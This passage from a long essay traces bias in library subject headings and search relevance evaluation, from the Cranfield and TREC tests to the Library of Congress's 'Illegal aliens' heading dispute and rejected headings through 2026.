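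The counts can't show how much bias remained in 2003, because they track only the complaints Berman made in 1971. Brian Watson's 2020 article on how LCSH treats asexuality, for example, deals with a subject that Berman never raised. A 2025 follow-up to Berman and Knowlton surveyed five decades of published criticism to see how critics' goals and the obstacles they see have changed. Some researchers have recently asked writers what they think of the headings on their own books, as Julia Bullard, Brian Watson and Catherine Purdome did in 2022 for "Indians of North America". Berman had left that heading alone while attacking several of its subdivisions. Cataloguers no longer have to retype cards, but British university libraries trying to reduce bias in their catalogues now face staff shortages and software limits.

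## 1958–2018: relevance becomes a score, and critics ask who sets it

While some librarians argued about the wording of headings, others wanted to know whether any cataloguing system was good at finding documents. Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, ran a small trial in 1953 with a collaborator named Thorne, who thought librarians' arguments "would be more fertile" if they included some measurements. The method Cleverdon went on to develop is still the usual way to test a search engine. It turns relevance into a number, so somebody has to judge what is relevant.

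### Cranfield and TREC

*Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes Cleverdon's first large test, which began in the late 1950s. Indexers described 18,000 papers under each of four competing schemes, and searchers then tested the schemes with 1,200 questions. Each question had one target paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper, so nobody had to decide what else might be relevant.

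The second test, Cranfield II, did need such decisions. For about 200 recent papers, Cleverdon asked each author to state the problem the paper addressed as a question and to rate how relevant each of the paper's references was to that question on a five-point scale. Students checked all 1,400 documents in the collection against every question and asked the authors about any others that looked relevant. The result was a test collection, a set of documents, questions and relevance judgments. Researchers can run the questions through any search system and score its results against the judgments.

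Cleverdon wanted a single set of judgments because separate ones had caused trouble in an earlier comparison, which Gull published in 1956. Two groups searched the same 15,000 catalogue entries for 98 requests, and each group decided for itself what was relevant. They interpreted the requests differently, and one was more generous than the other. Central judging solved this problem for the experimenters, although readers presumably still disagreed about what was relevant.

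By the 1990s, collections were too large for anyone to check every document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 and adopted a shortcut called pooling. Research groups ran the year's 50 topics through their own systems and sent NIST the results. NIST merged the top 100 or so documents from each set into a pool, which a paid assessor, typically a retired information analyst, then read. The assessor, who had usually written the topic, marked a document relevant if any part of it was. At two judgments a minute, the 73,000 or so judgments for one year took about 75 working days.

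Documents outside the pool normally count as irrelevant, though nobody has read them. Justin Zobel estimated that assessors would find at least twice as many relevant documents if they read the top 500 from each system instead of the top 100. He also found that a system's rank hardly changed when he removed the relevant documents that only it had found, so the missing judgments did not seem to favour particular systems.

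Sanderson reports one exception. Most of the relevant documents in one pool contained a word from the topic's title, but one system had found many that didn't. If that system had not contributed to the pool, it would have lost marks for finding them. Library catalogues use cross-references to deal with the same problem.

### Two assessors, two winners

TREC's early assessors could only answer yes or no when judging whether a document was relevant. Search companies preferred grades. Sanderson mentions a six-point scale at Microsoft and, for advertising results at Yahoo, the labels "Perfect, Excellent, Good, Fair, and Bad". People assigned documents to these named categories one at a time, much as cataloguers do, but the public saw only the resulting ranking. Companies now also use language models for this kind of grading.

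To score a ranking with grades, researchers commonly use normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which Kalervo Järvelin and Jaana Kekäläinen devised. It adds up the grades of the top *n* documents and gives less credit to those further down:

DCG(*n*) = rel₁ + rel₂/log₂2 + rel₃/log₂3 + … + relₙ/log₂*n*

nDCG(*n*) = DCG(*n*) / IDCG(*n*)

Here relᵢ is the grade of the document at rank *i*, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The divisors for ranks two, three and four are 1, 1.585 and 2.

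Suppose two systems, X and Y, rank the same four pages for the query "heart attack". Two assessors grade each page from 0 to 2. The first assessor imagines a searcher with chest pain, and the second imagines one recovering at home.

| Page | First assessor's grade | Second assessor's grade | Rank in X | Rank in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency instructions | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Rehabilitation exercises | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
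| A patient's account of recovery | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| List of symptoms | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With the first assessor's grades, X has a DCG of 2 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 = 2.5, and Y has 0 + 1 + 2/1.585 + 0 = 2.26. Dividing each by 3, the DCG of the best possible order, gives X a score of 0.83 and Y 0.75. The second assessor's grades reverse the scores, though neither assessor has made a mistake.

A test that uses only the first assessor's grades also doesn't measure how well X serves the recovering patient. X would still score 0.83 if it replaced the exercises and the patient's account with two advertisements for garden furniture.

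### Why the rankings survive disagreement

A reversal like this could make the whole method useless. To find out how often it happens, researchers rank a group of systems twice, with different assessors' judgments, and compare the two rankings using a statistic called Kendall's tau. For *n* systems, *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders:

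τ = 2(*C* − *D*) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so if the rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, 44 pairs are in the same order (*C*), one is in the opposite order (*D*), and tau is 0.96.

In the 1960s, Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton compared three versions of a search engine using relevance judgments from two sets of people, and the versions always came out in the same order. But Harter (1996) reviewed the literature in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* and argued that researchers had barely studied how disagreement about relevance affects the measurements.

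The best-known study is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), by Ellen Voorhees of NIST. It used topics from TREC's fourth year, for which NIST had collected judgments from one primary and two secondary assessors per topic, 14 people in all. The assessors disagreed a great deal. Of the documents that at least one of two assessors marked relevant, both had marked between 42% and 49%. Voorhees then ranked the competing systems repeatedly, using different combinations of these judgments. According to NIST, the mean tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.938, meaning that only about three in every hundred pairs of systems changed places. Other query sets, other measures and group judgments gave similar results.

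Later work found that assessors are interchangeable only up to a point. In a study Sanderson describes, Peter Bailey and colleagues compared two groups of subject experts with a group of motivated non-experts. The two expert groups ranked the systems similarly, but the non-experts ranked them differently.

The queries in the early TREC tests came with a paragraph explaining what the searcher wanted. Many newer collections have only the words that someone typed. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, had eight academics regrade documents for 43 such queries from 2019, with two people on each. On a four-grade scale their overlap with the original assessors was only 0.11 to 0.19, yet tau was still 0.88 to 0.90. (For Voorhees's study they list an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890, perhaps because it also covered another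 year of TREC.)

One query, about a speech disorder, was "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy". One annotator pictured a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other rejected nearly every document, picturing someone in medicine who needed the specific types. Annotators from outside the United States had trouble with queries about American subjects. Some systems built on large language models also ranked lower under the new grades, perhaps because they had adapted to the original assessors' opinions.

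### What the average leaves out

The rankings are stable partly because they average over many topics. If "heart attack" were one of 50 topics, changing the assessor would alter each system's mean score by less than 0.002. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees argues that the tests exist to compare systems, so disagreement matters only if it changes which system comes out ahead. That is a good defence for an engineer choosing between X and Y.

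It is less useful to the recovering patient. If the assessor didn't consider her needs, a system can leave out the pages she wants without losing points. And if every system neglects patients' accounts, an assessor who values those accounts will give them all lower scores but may leave their order unchanged. If so, tau would be 1 despite the fault they share, because it compares only their order.

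More assessors wouldn't necessarily help. Some early critics of test collections proposed ranking documents by the proportion of users who would consider them relevant. But if nine people in ten want emergency instructions, ten pages of emergency instructions could fill the first screen, and the tenth person would find nothing useful there. Harr Chen and David Karger instead treated two assessors' judgments as two legitimate readings of the query. Using TREC data, they showed that a system that deliberately varies its results finds more documents that satisfy at least one assessor. Designers can therefore measure whether results serve a minority reading, if they choose to.

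### Relevant to whom

The Cranfield tests relied on topical relevance, which counts a document as relevant if it is about the subject of the question. Coghlan, Chia and colleagues note in *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025) that evaluators still usually reduce relevance, a contested concept, to this "aboutness". Aboutness is practical because a stranger can check it without knowing anything about the searcher.

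Information scientists have long objected that people want more from a search than documents on the right topic. William Cooper distinguished topical relevance from utility, which can also depend on whether a source is credible or up to date. William Goffman pointed out that a document may stop being relevant once the reader has seen the same information elsewhere. A list of heart attack symptoms is useful to a man with chest pain but not to his cardiologist, who already knows them, even though the topic is the same for both.

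In 1973, Patrick Wilson, a librarian and philosopher, used the term situational relevance for how a document bears on a particular person's concerns, given what that person already knows. Hajibayova's *Guardians of the knowledge* quotes a broader definition by Tefko Saracevic, who treats relevance as a relation between information and a context that includes the person's "cognitive and affective states". On these accounts, a document has no relevance of its own, so an assessor has to imagine a reader, as Haykin's cataloguers did when they chose headings. According to Voorhees, the Cranfield tradition assumes that one set of judgments can represent all users.

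The theories are more convincing as criticism than as instructions. A system can't directly observe a searcher's fear or prior knowledge, and many people wouldn't want it to. The people who build the system seem to need some stand-in for the reader, but they can choose which one.

### "There is no shelf"

Many people thought web search had ended the old disputes about categories. The best-known version of this argument is *Ontology is Overrated* (2005) by Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet. He thought libraries needed categories because a physical book can stand in only one place. The Library of Congress, for example, puts the Balkan Peninsula on the same level as Asia in its history classes because of the number of books on the shelves. Shirky argued that web pages don't need these categories because they have no shelf.

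Shirky contrasted Yahoo's web directory with Google. Yahoo had hired a professional to organise the web into a hierarchy, which placed literature under the humanities, with only a link from entertainment. Google didn't categorise pages in advance, so people can search for pages containing both "obstreperous" and "Minnesota", a category no cataloguer would create. Cataloguers also have to predict which categories will last, and some filed books on Dresden under "East Germany", a country that no longer exists. Shirky also attacked cross-references, because people who write about "queer politics" and people who write about "the homosexual agenda" don't mean the same thing, and merging their terms in a catalogue hides the difference.

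*Clay Shirky Is Overrated* (2008), a librarian's blog post, credited Shirky with making cataloguers "spit up their morning coffee". Shirky was right about the shelf, and also that most people preferred the search box, since few used the directory Google offered beside its search results. But he also wrote that Google can "decide what goes with what after hearing from the user", and deciding what goes with what is a fair description of classification. Google still made that decision, but at a later stage, where readers couldn't see it.

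Shirky objected that Yahoo's users had no idea who its classifiers were or what biases they might have, but Google's users knew no more about the people who tuned its ranking. Search engines also treat some words as synonyms, such as "vocalist" and "singer", so they lose some of the differences that Shirky wanted to keep.

### The critics of ranking

Five years before Shirky's essay, Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* that ranking is political. They held that search engines systematically favour some sites and types of site over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. A preference for a type of site is closer to a category than a single odd result is. They feared that popular and wealthy sites would drown out the rest, and doubted that competition between search engines would prevent it. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*,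 they wanted companies to disclose their ranking rules in full and build more egalitarian search engines.

Laura Granka, who worked at Google and studied at Stanford, replied to them ten years later in *The Politics of Search* (2010). She pointed out that with a trillion documents on the web, some gatekeeping is necessary. A search engine applies the same rules to everyone, whereas newspaper editors decide case by case. The general principles of ranking were already public, she argued, and publishing the exact weights would mainly help spammers. It could also lead rival engines to copy one another, so that a site ranked low on one would rank low on all of them.

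Spam is a strong argument against disclosing a ranking formula in full, but not against disclosing what the formula is supposed to reward. A rule can also be applied uniformly without being neutral, as when Dewey's scheme classed every Mormon book as non-Christian.

Granka also compared clicks to votes. If users choose the third result more often than the first two, the engine can learn to move it up, so searchers help shape the ranking. The chapter *Does Google shape what we know?* makes a related objection to Introna and Nissenbaum, arguing that other media supply content, whereas a search engine only directs people's attention to what others have published. On this view, critics who dislike the results should blame the web or its users.

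This is a new version of the argument that biased headings merely reflect biased books. The pages and links that people publish give a search result a kind of literary warrant, and clicks add user warrant. But people mostly choose from the first few results, which the engine has already selected, and the majority's preference always wins. Hajibayova describes a 2015 study by Matthew Kay and colleagues, who found that Google's image results for occupations slightly exaggerated gender stereotypes, and that people rated results as better when they matched the stereotype. An engine that learned from those users could therefore keep the exaggeration.

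In *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014), the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie argues that such arguments are hard to settle by testing because no independent standard exists for the most relevant results. Engineers therefore adjust a system until its results look right to them, and companies then point to its technical character as a guarantee of impartiality. The judgments in the test collections also come from people to whom some documents looked right, so they don't supply an independent standard. Gillespie adds that people change their behaviour to suit the algorithms they depend on. A website owner who rewrites a page to rank higher also changes the evidence that the engine will use next time, so it is misleading to say that results merely reflect the web.

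Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) connected web search to the history of subject headings. Noble, who trained in library and information science, searched Google for "black girls" in 2011 and got a pornographic site as the first result. She drew on Berman's and Olson's criticism of library categories to argue that web search repeated an old problem, in which an institution describes a group of people in terms that suit someone else and presents the description as neutral. In a passage that Hajibayova quotes, Noble writes that such results particularly harm people who have struggled "for decades" against racist and sexist depictions.

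The comparison is imperfect because a cataloguer chose the heading "Yellow peril", whereas probably nobody at Google chose to put pornography at the top for "black girls". That result more likely came from the pages, links and clicks of a large industry. Noble answers that Google selected those signals, made money from advertising around the results and could change them. The pornography largely disappeared from the first page for that query in 2012, so Google evidently could change the results. But it published nothing like the Library of Congress's dated lists to show who had made the change or what complaint, if any, had prompted it. Europeans gained a right in 2014 to have some results about themselves delisted, but it covers only searches for a person's name, so it would not have helped here.

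Every ranking must prefer something, so no ranking can meet a demand to have no preferences. Coghlan and colleagues clarify the choice among preferences by comparing search engines to people in different jobs. A "customer servant" returns whatever fits the words of the query, while a "librarian" tries to work out what the searcher wants and may offer several possibilities. If someone searches for "black girls", the servant could defend a page of pornography by saying that the words match, but the librarian would have to consider that the searcher might be a Black girl.

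## 2014–2021: the dispute over the heading "Illegal aliens"

Google never explained why its results for "black girls" changed. But the Library of Congress publishes its decisions on headings, so readers can follow the dispute over "Illegal aliens" from the first complaint to the heading's replacement seven years later.

The first edition of the Library's list included "Aliens", meaning people who are not citizens of the country where they live. The Library added "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and reworded it as "Illegal aliens" in 1993. In an announcement that Taylor (2016) copied onto a personal blog, the Library said it based the heading on literary warrant, because books and reference works of the time used the phrase. Sanford Berman's library in Hennepin County had preferred "Undocumented workers" since 1981.

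### The students' proposal

Melissa Padilla, a Dartmouth College student who had once been an undocumented immigrant, came across the heading "Illegal aliens" in 2013 while doing research. She objected that people use the term to "criminalize the choices our parents made", according to the Alliance Cataloging Standing Group's *Providing alternative subject headings for controversial Library of Congress subject headings* (2019), a discussion paper for the Orbis Cascade Alliance, a consortium of academic libraries. Padilla took her objection to a campus group that campaigned for immigration reform.

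*A Path for Moving Forward with Local Changes* (George, Grant and colleagues, 2021) names Padilla and Óscar Rubén Cornejo Cásares as the leading students. John DeSantis, a Dartmouth librarian, helped them submit five proposals through SACO in June 2014. The main one was to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants". Anyone can email the Library a suggestion, but SACO is for institutions, so the students needed a librarian's help to use it.

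In December 2014 the Library of Congress refused to replace "Illegal aliens" with "Undocumented immigrants". It said that "Illegal aliens" was an "inherently legal heading", that it preferred legal terminology for such headings, and that mixing legal and non-legal concepts would make the list harder to maintain. In 2016 it added that the two phrases were not synonyms, because some of the people concerned are not immigrants and many have documents of some kind. It also noted that *Black's Law Dictionary*, one of its usual authorities, used "illegal aliens".

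The first reason is sound cataloguing. A student who overstays a visa has a passport and may intend to go home, so both words in "undocumented immigrant" can be inaccurate. But this is an objection only to the students' proposed replacement and doesn't justify keeping the existing heading. The second reason shows how much literary warrant depends on which literature the cataloguer consults. The Associated Press, whose style rules many American newspapers follow, had decided in 2013 that "illegal" should describe only actions, not people.

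### The Library's own solution

In January 2016 the librarian Tina Gross brought the American Library Association (ALA) a resolution she had written with several colleagues and some input from Berman. It called for the Library to adopt "Undocumented immigrants" and described the existing terminology as "dehumanizing, offensive, and inflammatory". The ALA's governing council passed it almost unanimously. Rojas reported in *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term 'Illegal Aliens'* that the students' effort began to make progress only once the ALA was involved.

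The Library's cataloguing, legal and research staff met on 19 February. The Library still rejected "Undocumented immigrants" but now accepted that "illegal aliens" had become pejorative, and it decided to name the act instead of describing the people. On 22 March it announced that it would replace "Illegal aliens" with two headings, used together: "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration".

"Aliens" would also become "Noncitizens", partly because readers took it to mean beings from other planets, which had no heading until 2007. Almost 100 headings needed revising, according to C&RL News' *Administrative action lands Library of Congress in "immigration" imbroglio* (2016). Rojas put the number of catalogue records at about 6,900.

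The new pair of headings avoided an insulting name but was less exact. "Noncitizens" also covers tourists and foreign students, and the two headings together don't show whether the noncitizens in a book are the ones who immigrated without authorisation. A study of how legal residents regard unauthorised immigration could have the same two headings as a study of people living in a country without permission.

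### Congress intervenes

On 13 April Diane Black, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, introduced H.R. 4926, the "Stopping Partisan Policy at the Library of Congress Act", which would have made the Library keep both old headings. By June it had 35 cosponsors, all Republicans. The Federation for American Immigration Reform, which campaigns for lower immigration, supported the bill and called the Library's plan a "blatant capitulation to political correctness". The bill went to a committee but no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2017).

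The Library's opponents had more success through its budget. In a report accompanying the 2017 spending bill for Congress and its agencies, the House Appropriations Committee (2016) instructed the Library, "to the extent practicable", to "maintain certain subject headings that reflect terminology used in title 8", the part of federal law on immigration. The instruction was only in the committee's report, although some later accounts place it in the bill itself. Such reports do not have the force of law, but an agency that ignores one has to ask the same committee for money the following year.

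Texas representatives Lamar Smith and John Culberson and senators Ted Cruz and Jeff Sessions criticized the Library in a letter that May. According to the Texas Tribune's *Lawmakers Rebuke Library of Congress Over Dropping "Illegal Alien" Language* (2016), they called the old headings "statutory legal terms of art" that nobody should replace without Congress's approval. They accused the Library of giving in to political pressure and warned of the burden on the thousands of libraries that use its headings.

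The presidents of the ALA and its cataloguing division had already written to the Appropriations Committee in April. They argued that literary warrant changes as usage does, and that people now associated the terms with nativism and racism. They also said there was a compelling case that accepted professional cataloguing standards required the change.

Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat on the committee, tried to delete the instruction. Four Republicans voted with her, but she lost by one vote, according to her fellow Democrat Joaquin Castro in a House debate (*Providing for Consideration of H.R. 5325, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017*, Congressional Record, 2016). The House Rules Committee then refused to allow the full House to vote on the matter.

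Castro got ten minutes to speak by objecting that the instruction was an unfunded mandate. A Republican colleague called this a textbook misuse of the unfunded-mandate rule. Castro told members that the Library had added 4,934 headings in 2015 and that Congress had never before legislated on a heading. The House voted 231–170 to proceed with the bill and passed it the next day.

In May, the Library put the new headings on a tentative list and invited the public to comment through an online survey, as infoDOCKET's *Library of Congress Offering Chance for Public to Comment* (2016) reported. The March announcement had mentioned the list but not the survey. The Library then left the matter undecided for five years.

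### From "transparent" to "neutral"

Congress enacted the spending law on 5 May 2017. The explanatory statement published with it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 2017* (2017), replaced the House committee's instruction about title 8 with a paragraph on procedure. The paragraph directed the Library to publish its process for adding and changing headings. The process should be "clearly defined, transparent", and open to comment from stakeholders, including those in Congress. It should also "consider appropriate sources of common terminology", including statutes and legal reference works as well as websites, general reference works and the titles of books in the collection.

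This paragraph did not prohibit the change, and the Library could have gone ahead in 2017 by following the procedure. It may have been unwilling to defy the people who set its budget. The libraries of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee later wrote that Congress had blocked the change, which describes the effect well enough. When ALA representatives asked for an update in June 2019, the Library declined to give more information or a date.

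The Library of Congress probably did respond to the paragraph on procedure in Congress's directive. It now has a public page that explains how a cataloguer prepares a proposal and how its staff review it. On that page, the Library invites comments from "lawmakers" as well as librarians and the public, and gives statutory language as an example of what to research for a legal topic. The page doesn't mention the directive, but it includes nearly everything Congress asked for.

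The page refers readers to instruction sheet H 204, "Evaluating Subject Proposals", for the criteria used to judge proposals. Under H 204, which the Library issued in 2017, a proposed heading should "employ neutral (i.e., unbiased) terminology". The Library added this test of the heading itself without Congress asking for it. Its 2017 paragraph, which doesn't include the word "neutral", covers who can comment and which sources the Library should consult. Some cataloguers say the test has since hampered attempts to improve the list.

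The test favours neutral words, which helps when both sides accept the same word as neutral. It would not have settled the earlier dispute, because the students and the ALA considered "Illegal aliens" a slur, while its defenders considered it the ordinary legal term and "undocumented" a euphemism.

### What libraries did while they waited

A library can change the headings in its own catalogue without federal permission. The Alliance's paper reported that by November 2019 at least 30 libraries, library systems and consortia had added "Undocumented immigrants" to their records, and some had also removed the old heading. George and colleagues describe the findings of an ALA working group that surveyed libraries that autumn and received 40 responses. The group had written directly to libraries known to have made the change, so the survey is better evidence of how they did it than of how common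 it was. George and colleagues don't say how many libraries used each method.

The quickest method was to add the new term and keep the old one beside it. The University of Colorado Boulder did this with a script that it reran every month to catch new records. Readers could search by either term but still saw the offensive one. A librarian there told American Libraries that Boulder kept the old term because it belongs to national cataloguing programmes and wanted to follow their guidelines.

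Other libraries, such as Bard College's, replaced the heading in the records themselves. This removed the phrase completely, but each new batch of records from outside brought it back, and automatic updating services could undo the corrections.

A third method left the records alone and changed only what readers saw on screen. California State University's libraries did this in January 2020 with rules that altered twelve headings. Their records would still update normally if the Library of Congress changed the headings, but staff continued to see the old terms. The State University of New York didn't want its staff to see them either, so it changed both the display and the records between June and August 2020. Its rules still couldn't change the headings on e-books and journal articles in its software supplier's central index.

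The working group asked libraries how long the work took, but George and colleagues report no totals in hours or money. They mostly describe staff time and the effort of reaching agreement. Cataloguers overlooked headings filed elsewhere in the alphabet, such as "Children of illegal aliens", and libraries chose different replacements for "Alien detention centers". Some libraries that replaced "Aliens" discovered that cataloguers had been using it for books about extraterrestrials.

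Consortia also had to get their members to agree. Orbis Cascade received its first request in March 2019 and surveyed its 37 member institutions the following year. Of the 25 that replied, 23 wanted a common policy. The consortium's council approved the change in September 2020. Readers saw it in January 2021, almost two years after the first request, even though Orbis Cascade had based its rules on California State's.

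Some of the delay came from doubts about whether libraries should correct headings themselves. One Orbis Cascade cataloguer feared a "slippery slope", since the Library's list has many other biased headings and each could prompt a similar request. Another had just told a colleague that the authorised name for Myanmar was still "Burma". Libraries would lose much of the benefit of sharing a standard if each made its own corrections.

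Berman had little patience with such worries. In a 2017 interview with Gross, he said the greatest failure of 2016 was that so few libraries had changed their own catalogues, and blamed a "numbing deference to distant authorities". He had a point, since software had made overriding a heading much easier than it was when Dorothy Porter did it at Howard. But local changes helped only the readers of the libraries that made them.

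There is little evidence of what those readers thought. Of the 34 libraries that answered a question about reactions, 26 had received only positive comments, but these came mainly from staff and administrators. Very few libraries had heard from the public.

### The 2021 decision and its critics

In April 2021 the Biden administration told US immigration agencies to stop using "illegal alien". The Library completed a new report on the headings in August and announced the change on 12 November. "Aliens" became "Noncitizens", and "Illegal aliens" became two headings, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". The Government Publishing Office's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings "Aliens" and "Illegal Aliens"* gives the example of a statistical report on the legal status of foreign-born people, which lost the heading "Illegal aliens—United States—Statistics" and gained two, one beginning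 with each new term.

This was the March 2016 plan with "Unauthorized" changed to "Illegal". The new wording is closer to the statute's and still follows the Associated Press's rule, because it describes an act, rather than a person, as illegal.

Five days after the announcement, Cruz (2021) and another Republican senator, Mike Braun, wrote to the Librarian of Congress, calling the decision "politically-motivated and Orwellian". They argued that an index should use the words of the material it indexes. English speakers had used "alien" for foreigners since the fourteenth century, Congress had used it in the Naturalization Act of 1790, and current immigration law defines it as anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States. They cited a count that found "illegal alien" 33 times in the Immigration and Nationality Act. They also accused the Library of disregarding the 2017 directive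 by relying on dictionaries and usage data instead of statutes.

The senators' case is strongest on consistency and evidence. The Library had cited legal usage in 2014, and the law had not changed since. In its 2021 report, as the senators quoted it, the Library admitted that the usage data did not give "a clear picture of a significant trend". It also cited a newer edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which notes that many people now view "illegal alien" as a "snarl-phrase". But the same entry also records others' objection to "undocumented immigrant" as a euphemism.

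The argument from the directive is weaker. Congress told the Library to consider statutory language along with several other kinds of source, but did not say that statutes should prevail. The senators also wrote that Congress had required an online forum for comments, but the 2017 paragraph does not mention one. Even the statute is less uniform than they suggested. In the count they cited, "unauthorized alien" appeared 21 times and "undocumented alien" 18 times, so "illegal alien" made up fewer than half of the uses of the three phrases.

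American law is also an odd authority for a list that libraries use around the world. The National Library of New Zealand told cataloguers there, in *Changes to the Library of Congress subject heading 'Illegal aliens'*, that it was updating its records to match. A 2022 article published by the American Historical Association observed that the headings have mostly reflected the US government's perspective. Critics of the list consider that a fault, but the senators thought the headings should follow federal law.

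The charge of political motive is hard to assess. The timing supports it, since the Library acted in the same year as the new administration. But the Library had made nearly the same decision in 2016, after a review by its own staff, and didn't carry it out because Congress objected. If politics explains the 2021 change, it probably also explains why the Library kept the heading for the previous five years.

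As a compromise, the senators proposed that the Library keep the old headings and add cross-references from the newer terms. The Library had planned the reverse in 2016, with "Illegal aliens" as a cross-reference to the new headings. Under both plans, a reader could type either phrase and reach the same books, so the disagreement was about which phrase the Library should present as the proper name for these people.

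The American Library Association's *ALA Welcomes Removal of Offensive 'Illegal aliens' Subject Headings* (2021) praised the decision, but the Library never adopted the term the ALA had asked for. The students, the ALA's council and a working group the ALA set up in 2016 had all wanted "Undocumented immigrants", though the working group made an exception for books about people who weren't immigrants. The new heading still contained the word "illegal", although Padilla had objected that the old one criminalised her parents' choices.

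Some legal scholars had already objected to the word "illegal" in 2016, arguing that immigration violations are civil matters. Overstaying a visa is a civil violation, but crossing the border without inspection is a federal crime. The scholars also pointed out that children whose parents brought them to the country had not chosen to break any law.

The change was a relief to the University of Wisconsin libraries, which no longer needed the local fix they had been planning. Libraries that had already made a local fix had to decide whether to keep "Undocumented immigrants" or return to the national standard. One of the Orbis Cascade cataloguers had foreseen this in 2019 and thought the hardest part of reversing a local change might be remembering to do it.

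## 2005–2026: rejected headings and places renamed by government order

Ordinary proposals to the Library of Congress are a better guide to an outside library's influence than the one about "Illegal aliens", because few get as much attention. In 2025 and 2026 the Library renamed its headings for a gulf, a mountain and a lake to match presidential orders, and outsiders had almost no time to object.

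### How a proposal becomes a heading

*Seeking Approval, Confronting Objectivity* (Bailund, Tomaras and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for proposing a new heading. The cataloguer cites a book that no existing heading fits as literary warrant. Reference works help define the topic, and the cataloguer can show user warrant with reviews, blog posts or social media threads. The proposal also lists variant terms and links the new heading to broader and related headings.

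Staff in the Library's policy division put the proposal on a monthly tentative list and take comments. They then approve the heading, send it back for revision or reject it. Outside libraries can propose and comment, but only the Library decides. The Library used to hold open monthly meetings on the proposals, and some outside librarians want it to resume them.

Fox (2026) complains in *Library of Congress*, a post on the academic librarians' blog ACRLog, that the division moves "notoriously slowly". Fox writes that the comment period normally lasts three weeks and a decision takes a few months, or six months or more for a complex change.

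Proposals that follow an existing pattern are the easiest to get approved. LCSH has "Boating with dogs", so a cataloguer with a book on boating with cats should have little trouble adding a heading for it.

When the Library of Congress doesn't accept a proposal, it publishes the reason in a summary of decisions. Its *Editorial Meeting Number 2103* (2021) names the policy specialist responsible for that month's list. Many of the reasons are routine corrections. In the *Summary of Decisions, LCSH/LCC Editorial Meeting Number 03* (2023), staff told a cataloguer not to use "Creoles" for a book about the Philippines, because LCSH limits that word to mixed-race people in Louisiana. The book was about the children of Spanish colonisers, so staff suggested "Spaniards—Philippines".

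### Reasons for rejection

Bailund and her three co-authors read the summaries from July 2005 to December 2024, looking for rejections that relied on neutrality. Staff were using that argument years before 2017, when instruction sheet H 204 began requiring neutral terminology.

In 2008 the Library of Congress rejected the heading "Water scarcity". Cataloguers had been putting books on water shortages under "Water-supply", adding "Water conservation" or "Water resources management" where necessary, and the Library saw no reason to change this practice. It considered "Water-supply" neutral because cataloguers could use it without making "a judgment about the relative abundance of water".

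That reasoning confuses whether a book is about scarcity with whether water is in fact scarce. A cataloguer has to decide only the first, which is usually obvious. Under the Library's practice, a study of a city running out of water shares its main heading with a history of municipal waterworks. Adding "Water conservation" helps a little, but conservation is a response to shortage, and many books about shortages are not about conservation.

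The Library also rejected "Dive bars" in 2010 and "Banana republics" in 2015 as pejorative. More often, it declined to start a new pattern of headings. It rejected "White fragility" in 2020 because LCSH had no headings that attribute an emotion or personality trait to a particular race or ethnic group. But Bailund and colleagues found one, "Post-apartheid depression", which the Library had added in 2010 for the feelings of white Afrikaners.

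The Library also rejected headings because it thought existing ones were enough. It puts books on food deserts, areas with little access to nutritious food, under "Food security", reasoning that governments and organisations define food deserts differently, often to suit a political agenda. In 2017 it rejected "Genocide denial", arguing that a heading covers both the positive and negative aspects of a topic, so "Genocide" was enough. A reader who wants studies of denial then has to search through everything on genocide.

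In 2011 the Library rejected "Butch/femme (Gender identity)" as too narrow for a general list, although the list has a heading for "Madagascar hissing cockroaches as pets". It accepted "Butch and femme (Lesbian culture)" a year later. In 2020 it rejected a proposal to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners", saying that staff could not examine all the existing records. They would have needed to check each one because many juvenile delinquents never go to prison.

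Bailund and colleagues conclude that the Library has used neutrality to keep out headings that name prejudice or describe the lives of marginalised people. Their examples show that the Library applies its rules unevenly, but LCSH is so large that a determined critic can find an exception to almost any rule.

The study also has no rejection rate and no comparison with approved proposals, so it can't show that a heading about racism is less likely to succeed than one about cockroaches. The article argues for reform, and one of its authors, Tina Gross, helped write the ALA's 2016 resolution on "Illegal aliens". But it also lists successes, including "Historically Black colleges and universities" in 2022 and "Gender-affirming care" in 2023. "White privilege" failed in 2011 and 2016, then succeeded in 2022 with "(Social structure)" added.

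A better test would be to take every proposal from a few years of the Library's own lists, sort them by topic without looking at the outcomes, and compare approval rates. Even this would miss changes that the Library makes to headings it approves. For example, librarians proposed "Blackface" with "Racism in popular culture" as its broader term. The Library approved the heading but put it under "Impersonation", and removed the mention of intent to insult Black people from the scope note.

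### "White flight"

The most detailed case in the study is a 2024 proposal from the African American Subject Funnel Project, a group of librarians who prepare headings together. They proposed the heading "White flight" for the movement of white residents out of areas where Black people or other groups were moving in. As literary warrant they cited Kevin Kruse's 2005 book *White Flight*, about Atlanta, and they also cited two encyclopedias and Wikipedia. They gave "White exodus" as a variant and "Migration, Internal", "Race relations" and "White people–Migrations" as broader terms.

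The Library rejected the proposed heading. It wrote that LCSH had no established pattern that combined migration with the social reasoning behind it, and that introducing one, "particularly in this case", would contradict the preference for neutral terminology in H 204.

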